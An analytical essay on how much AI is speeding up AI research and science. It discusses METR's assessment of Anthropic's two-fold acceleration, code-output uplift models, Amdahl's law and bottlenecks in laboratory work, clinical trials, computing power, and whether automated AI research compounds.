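METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2 times the original, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the help. But Anthropic's staff already used some AI before October 2025, and this calculation leaves out its contribution then.

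The interviews are evidence that AI played a large role in the speed-up, but they don't measure how large. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and staff didn't agree on how much AI contributed. Researchers also said that AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, though some saw "signs of life".

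A rival explanation does not involve AI agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (short posts, begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training, only later.

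This objection is serious because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so Anthropic's could too, even if its agents contributed little. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with part of this objection. METR also thinks AI has since become the main cause, and its reasons might answer the rest, but Anthropic redacted them.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer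 from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Readers can therefore check the reasoning about the index, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

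### What Anthropic said in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had given the factor as about 2 instead of less than 2.

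The difference mattered because of a promise in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold.

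Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

METR had already objected to evidence in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's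 models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests to measure, which left it less sure of its conclusions.

### Eight times as much code

Other figures from Anthropic are far higher than 2. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The median answer in a March survey was 4. The company also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

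People may overestimate how much AI helps them, as programmers in METR's study did. METR (2026) has surveyed AI users about both their speed and the value of what they produce, and considers such surveys flawed but cheap to run. Counting lines of code doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but coding is only part of a researcher's job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase means for research. Kwa (2026) defines an uplift of 2 as the benefit of having every researcher do everything twice as fast. The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

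research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half and assumes that AI does not help with the other half, which includes thinking, writing and discussion. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

That formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work. Kwa therefore tried others, using a number σ for how easily additional code can make up for a shortage of other work:

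| σ | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (good substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes faster, and more time on other work. For them to produce eight times as much code, AI must then have made coding more than 20 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount. The uplift is nearly 3 in both cases.

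Kwa also argues that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code.

This argument assumes that researchers write code only when it is the most useful thing they could do. One reader objected that if other work is a bottleneck, an eightfold increase in code shows that people are writing code they don't need. They might do so because coding with AI is fun, as Kwa accepts, or because managers notice code. Much of the new code may also go into products such as Claude Code, which can earn money without advancing research.

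The new lines may also be worth less than the old ones:

- AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66.
- AI code is often longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.83, the uplift falls to about 2.
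- Cheap code tempts people into work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

A colleague of Kwa's thought the eightfold increase might amount to only about 2.5 times as much useful code after allowing for both long-winded and low-value code. That would be an uplift of only 1.6 by the simple formula.

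Kwa replies that long-winded AI code can't explain most of the growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level over the next two quarters. AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's best guess for the uplift is about 2.5.

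The argument gives good reason to think the gain is far smaller than eightfold, but weaker reason to think it is more than twofold. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and having someone compare samples of old and new code.

### Why progress rises less than researchers' output

Faster researchers still need computing to test their ideas, and they don't have 2.8 times as many chips. Kwa cites a formula from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

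research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

With computing held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace, even though its staff were already producing far more code.

Cotra thinks doubling progress takes much more than 3.5 times the labour. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, researchers must supply three to double the total. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding new methods, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Under other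 assumptions, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, sustaining the faster pace for several months might by now take about 10 times the labour.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported. But the match only weakly supports either figure, since the polls were informal and the 10 depends on several rough assumptions. Kwa's estimate would fit badly with Cotra's model. In the example above, an uplift of 2.83 would raise the contribution from new methods to about 1.7 units and total progress from 2 units to 2.7, a factor of only 1.3. So either the uplift grew a lot between spring and October, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Cotra's model overestimates the uplift needed to produce it. Whether the speed-up will compound, with each model helping to build the next one sooner, is a separate question.

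### Sixty tasks

A single number for uplift also doesn't show which parts of the job AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list those parts. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, which economists use to study automation. Its entries for computer researchers are too vague to help here. For example, one task is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

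Epoch AI's list breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service to customers reliable. Epoch AI gave each task a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
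| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether AI is taking over new kinds of work or getting better at the work it already does. Researchers could also estimate their uplift on each task, which should be easier than estimating it for the whole job.

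Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. The list describes how people develop AI now, and AI systems might not need some of the steps, such as writing a memo about results they could share directly. An average rating could also mislead, because nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply.

### Why the models are getting harder to measure

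METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Among recent models, it has doubled roughly every four months. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues extended the tests because the old ones were becoming too easy for newer models. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

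Long tasks are hard to use as a test because METR needs to know how long they take people, and some are so long that METR has to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any particular horizon, though it could also be distorted if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks.

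Open-ended tasks are harder still, because someone has to judge the results. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the earlier evidence on research taste and show why a doubling on well-specified tasks may not mean a doubling in everything AI researchers do.

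Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used index scores to extrapolate METR's chart and predict the length of tasks that models should complete 80% of the time. The predicted lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This slow growth is a better reason than the gap itself to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to research, because some gap is unsurprising when real tasks are messier than benchmarks.

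### Other companies, and the same company without AI

The figure of 2 applies to one company. METR has not published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, and the factor of 1.4, which comes from all developers' models, does not show the speed-up at either company. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forecaster's essay from spring 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.6 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That estimate came from an outsider, covered only one part of AI development, and was made before Anthropic announced Mythos.

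No one can observe how much research Anthropic would have done in the same year without AI. METR compared the company with its own past, when it had different staff and methods and already had some help from AI. An experiment would be better, but METR has found it hard to recruit programmers who will work without AI, and a company competing with other AI developers is unlikely to make its researchers work that way.

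A company could more easily stagger access to each new model. It could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its teams immediately and to the rest six weeks later. Reviewers who don't know which teams had it would then judge what each team achieved. Everyone would keep the older model in the meantime, so few people would have reason to refuse. This would measure the benefit of one new model rather than of AI as a whole, and teams that share code would partly share the benefit. But it would separate AI's contribution from those of hiring and new training methods, which the index can't do.

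## How do faster tasks translate into faster discovery?

AI could make a scientist's data analysis ten times as fast without the project finishing much sooner, because the other steps would still take as long as before. Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest limits the gain.

### Amdahl's law

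Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes pT ÷ s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI removes 38% of the hours, 62% remain, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6 times.

Suppose 30% of a project is physical work that AI can't speed up. Making the other 70% ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.7 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast raises that figure only to 3.26. However good the AI becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 times.

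*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of the total time and agents do it 20 times as fast, engineers get an accepted design only 1.235 times as fast, because they still have to specify, debug and check it. The paper adds that in real work, some steps run in parallel. A biologist may spend two weeks analysing old data while new cells grow for six weeks. Cutting the analysis to a day saves nearly two weeks of work, but the next result arrives no sooner.

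### Moving people to the slow steps

Amdahl's law also assumes that people can put the time they save into the steps that remain slow. Imagine a laboratory with three people at the bench and seven at desks, which finishes 12 projects a year. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast but nobody changes jobs, the three at the bench can still support only 12 projects. If desk workers can do bench work, the best split is roughly eight at the bench and two at desks, which gives about 32 projects, or 2.7 times as many. Moving one more person to the bench would leave one at a desk, who could handle only about 17 projects.

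The gain can be larger still if researchers can replace some slow work with fast work, for example by running more simulations so that they need fewer experiments. The number σ, which Kwa used for code at Anthropic, measures how easily they can do this:

speed-up = [(1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

When σ is 0, every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches s^p, which has no upper limit. With 30% physical work, the results are:

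| σ | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 5.0 | No limit |

These three numbers match the features that the economist Benjamin Jones identifies as decisive in any field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025): the share of tasks AI performs (p), how productive it is at them (s) and how strong the bottlenecks are (a lower σ means stronger bottlenecks). Companies' benchmarks mostly measure s, but once s is large, p and σ matter much more.

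### Anthropic's study of scientists

Jones also led Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff. The study estimates how much AI could speed up each field by combining 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model.

The team sorted the sessions using SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that SciNet's creators built it with language models and checked it against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. A model then assigned each session to a task. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, it chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time.

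The sessions don't match how researchers spend their time:

| Type of work | Share of research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The surveyed scientists used Claude least for the work they considered most important to their results. They ranked ideas first in importance and data gathering second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) notes that the respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. Some sessions that the model classified as something else may also have included thinking about ideas.

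The team also needed to estimate how much of each task AI could do, so it had language models compare tasks two at a time, as in Co-Scientist's tournaments. On the top-rated fifth of tasks, scientists used Claude about twice as much, and Claude Code four times as much, as the time those tasks take would predict, which is some evidence that the ratings are sensible. The ratings also correlated at 0.78 with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, but SciNet's figures for that also came from language models, so the correlation may partly result from language models giving similar ratings.

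新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account, describes the economic model. The team converted the ratings into five levels of AI involvement, from 0 to 100% of a task's hours. By this measure, today's AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the research hours in a field, with a median of 38%. In the model, a researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent costs $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so replacing that hour costs $6. Researchers then spend more of their effort on what AI can't do.

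The model gives these multiples of current output for the same budget:

| Field | Today's AI, fully adopted | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | Nearly 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

The team presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. For today's AI, the results mostly follow from the ratings. Applying Amdahl's law alone to 27% and 52% of hours gives speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.1, close to the lowest and highest results in the study. If the models overrated what AI can do, the speed-ups are too high by about as much.

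The figure of 16 is roughly the ratio of two prices, $95 and $6. It applies to a field that spends its whole salary budget on AI, and it would double if AI cost half as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. Sixteen times as much analysis would lead to sixteen times as many discoveries only if the additional questions were as good as the old ones.

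Physical work takes about 40% of research time in chemistry, biology and materials science. By Amdahl's law, these fields could speed up by at most 2.5 times, yet the study gives 3 to 4, probably because scientists in its model can replace some physical work with other work. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives 3.3. The result for laboratory science therefore depends on whether more thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed.

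The study also covers only research hours. SciNet estimates that teaching, reviewing and other duties take 63.4% of researchers' time. In a 45-hour week, 38% of the remaining time is about six hours, close to the seven that scientists in Google's survey said they save.

A month later, Anthropic published *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), an experiment that tested part of this chain. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two free months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, and many people in the control group used AI too (35% for analysis, against 42% of those given Claude Code). But the result is what one would expect if AI sped up the early steps of a project more than the later ones.

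### Experiments

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asked researchers whether the best conceivable AI could make mental tasks about 100 times as fast and physical ones about 25 times as fast. These are assumed upper limits. If 40% of the time a project takes is physical work that gets no faster, making the mental work 100 times as fast makes the whole project about 2.5 times as fast. Also doubling the speed of the physical work raises that to about 4.9 times, whereas making the mental work infinitely fast instead would add almost nothing.

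Automated laboratories are the most direct way to speed up physical work. In 2020 Burger, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported on a mobile robot that did 688 experiments in eight days. The robot searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and a program used the results of each batch to choose the next one. It found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI scientists could order experiments from outside laboratories much as a program calls an online service. Companies already carry out single stages of research for others, so a laboratory wouldn't need to buy its own robots.

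A robot can't make cells grow faster, but it can run many cultures at once. Suppose there are 32 possible explanations for a result and each experiment takes two months. A researcher who rules out half the remaining explanations each time needs five experiments, or ten months. A laboratory that can test all 32 at once needs two months, though it pays for many more experiments. Testing in parallel doesn't work when researchers need the first result to design the second experiment.

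The time between steps can also matter more than the steps themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's chemical analysis. Claude returned its two results in 23 and 19 minutes and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, a chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour for each sample, but the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of those four days must have gone to waiting or other work, so having Claude do the chemist's analysis without reducing the other delays would save less than an hour per sample.

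Scientists can also get more from the same number of experiments by choosing better ones. Amdahl's law leaves this out, because it assumes that a discovery always takes the same amount of work. In fact,

discoveries per year = experiments per year × share that lead to a discovery

If better predictions raise the share of experiments that lead to a discovery from one in 20 to one in 10, discoveries double even though no experiment is faster. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, better designs raise output just as much as better testing. The protein work gives some evidence that AI can improve designs. Two outside laboratories tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets, and some of the strongest bound several times more tightly than the best published result.

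A prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. Google DeepMind (2024) notes that finding one protein's structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, while anyone can look up AlphaFold's prediction for free. For uses that need only an approximate shape, researchers can skip the slow experiment.

### Checking

Faster experiments put more pressure on whoever has to check the results. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists took much longer to re-examine the data. They concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the A-Lab's software had misread the X-ray measurements.

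Codreanu and colleagues found the same shift in Google's survey, in which many scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that mathematics and other formal subjects will speed up sooner because programs can check their results. For example, OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof written in Lean and checked within a day, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira would have needed months to review their agents' output.

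Researchers can reduce this work by checking earlier. For example, an automatic check for repeated test questions would have caught the worst error in the AI Scientist's accepted paper before the system wrote any drafts. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that experts could use laboratory know-how that models lack to discard weak proposals before anyone tests them. That takes less time than checking finished results, but it still takes up a few experts' time.

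A bolder way to redesign the work is to enlarge the project instead of finishing it sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about Amdahl's law in 1988, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recalls. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its year on experiments and 70% on analysis, and AI makes analysis ten times as fast. If the laboratory keeps the same timetable, it can do ten times as much analysis, so

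work done = 0.3 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 times as much

This figure is much larger than the 2.7 times that Amdahl's law gives, but the laboratory still has only the same experiments to analyse. The larger figure is useful for an astronomer with a huge archive of unexamined images, but of little use to a chemist who has already learned everything possible from ten measurements.

### Clinical trials

The best-known slow stage in drug development is testing in people. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced drugs AI has helped discover. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a drug candidate. Human tests began in late 2021. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had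 fewer than 20 people, so the company needed a larger trial.

*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the trial began in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which would bring the whole process to ten or eleven years. If AI had chosen the drug instantly, patients would get it 18 months earlier, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

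AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised this to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would take just as long. Rentosertib is only one drug, so it can't show whether AI improves the success rate.

More effective drugs also need smaller trials. A common rule of thumb is

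patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the usual variation between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, but one that works twice as well needs only 100. Amodei makes a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and points out that regulators cleared the first covid-19 vaccines within about a year. But those trials were fast partly because infections were common and governments paid for factories in advance. A smaller trial also doesn't shorten the time needed to see whether a drug causes harm after three years.

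### Computing power

In AI research, the experiments are training runs, so a limited supply of chips can delay research, as lab work does in chemistry. Chips can limit even theoretical work, since someone has to decide how much computing to use on an open problem.

Choosing experiments well also saves computing. In Sherburn's tests, it let Claude Opus 5.5 match the best human experts with less than half as much computing. Researchers can also try ideas on small models first, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, which saves a lot of computing when a small model behaves like a large one. If a method helps only at full size, researchers still need a full-size run, and thousands of agents would have to wait for it.

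### Ideas become harder to find

Removing these limits speeds research up, but the remaining discoveries may also become harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in a 2020 paper. Their equation is

growth rate of ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

This is Agrawal and colleagues' equation for new ideas, divided by the stock of existing ideas. In practice, Bloom and colleagues measure the growth of something that ideas improve, such as crop yields or the power of a chip.

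Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that keeping up this pace now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was. The team found similar declines in several other industries.

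The data on chips end in 2014, after about 21 doublings, so an 18-fold rise means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If that continued, a one-time tripling of research output would speed up progress at first, but the pace would return to where it started after eight more doublings, because 1.15⁸ is about 3. AI that makes scientists more productive once would therefore speed up progress only temporarily, and research output would have to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

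### When would AI research compound?

AI could keep research output growing if better AI does more of the work of improving AI. Suppose AI does all of this research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let k be the amount of research needed for the next doubling, divided by the amount needed for the last one. Then

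time for next doubling = time for last doubling × k ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| k | Months for the next three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress keeps accelerating |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12 | The pace stays the same |
| 3 | 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress fades |

Progress accelerates if each doubling increases research output by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next doubling. The threshold for k is lower than 2 if the copies duplicate one another's work. If twice as many AI researchers produce only 1.6 times as much useful research, k has to be below 1.6 for progress to accelerate.

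The 15% for chips corresponds to a k of 1.15, well below either threshold, so progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. But chip research also needs factories and equipment, which don't double when software improves, and nobody has a reliable estimate of k for AI software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects AI research to get harder, as other fields have. It argues that automation could outweigh this effect but leaves open which effect will show up first. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but a single rise is compatible with all three rows of the table.

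The calculation also assumes that people and physical resources don't limit the pace of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops part of this assumption. In its model, only people can do some research tasks, and tasks can't easily replace one another (σ is below 1). Better AI can then help either by doing more research per chip or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

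Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping. In the strictest case, where σ is 0 and people must do 10% of the work, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. If the human share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times. Near the limit, with a k of 1.5, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling cuts the human share by more than a third, from 10% to below 6.7% and then to below 4.4%. Making agents cheaper would not be enough if they could still do only the same tasks, just as adding robots to Cunningham and Shetty's orchard doesn't help pick the high apples that robots can't reach.

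*Efficiency vs Capability* leaves out limits on the computing needed for training and experiments. These limits would act like tasks that AI can't take over, unless better software also meant that researchers needed fewer or smaller training runs.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of fast progress assume AI will take over nearly all of these tasks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that if trends hold, in under a decade agents may match people on research projects that take months. It cites economic models in which automated AI research then compresses many years of progress into months. About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expect AI to carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and 64% expect this by 2035, while 16% think it never will. Most of those surveyed were already active AI users, so other scientists may be more doubtful.

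FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, is more cautious about the near term. In October it gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its warning thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. It gave a 43% chance that the "automated research intern" OpenAI announced in September meets a strict definition of the term. These forecasts are about milestones and don't estimate how fast research would go afterwards.

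Economists expect some tasks to remain weak links that hold back everything that depends on them. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make that user 100 million times as productive. He still thinks AI could well raise economic growth above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but more slowly than the machines' speed suggests.

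*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases a similar view on the history of automation. It estimates that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a person doubles in about 24 years. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, but the tasks people keep still limit total output.

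Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is lower because he assumed AI would take over very few tasks. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, he estimated that companies could profitably automate 4.6% of them. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did that 4.6% instantly and for free, output would rise by only 5%. His estimate now looks too low for research, since agents already do much of the coding at AI companies.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the remaining slow tasks, rather than about how clever the models will become. If AI and robots keep taking over those tasks, the forecast that years of research will be compressed into months is arithmetically possible. If even 5% of the work stays at human speed and nothing can replace it, research can't go more than 20 times as fast.
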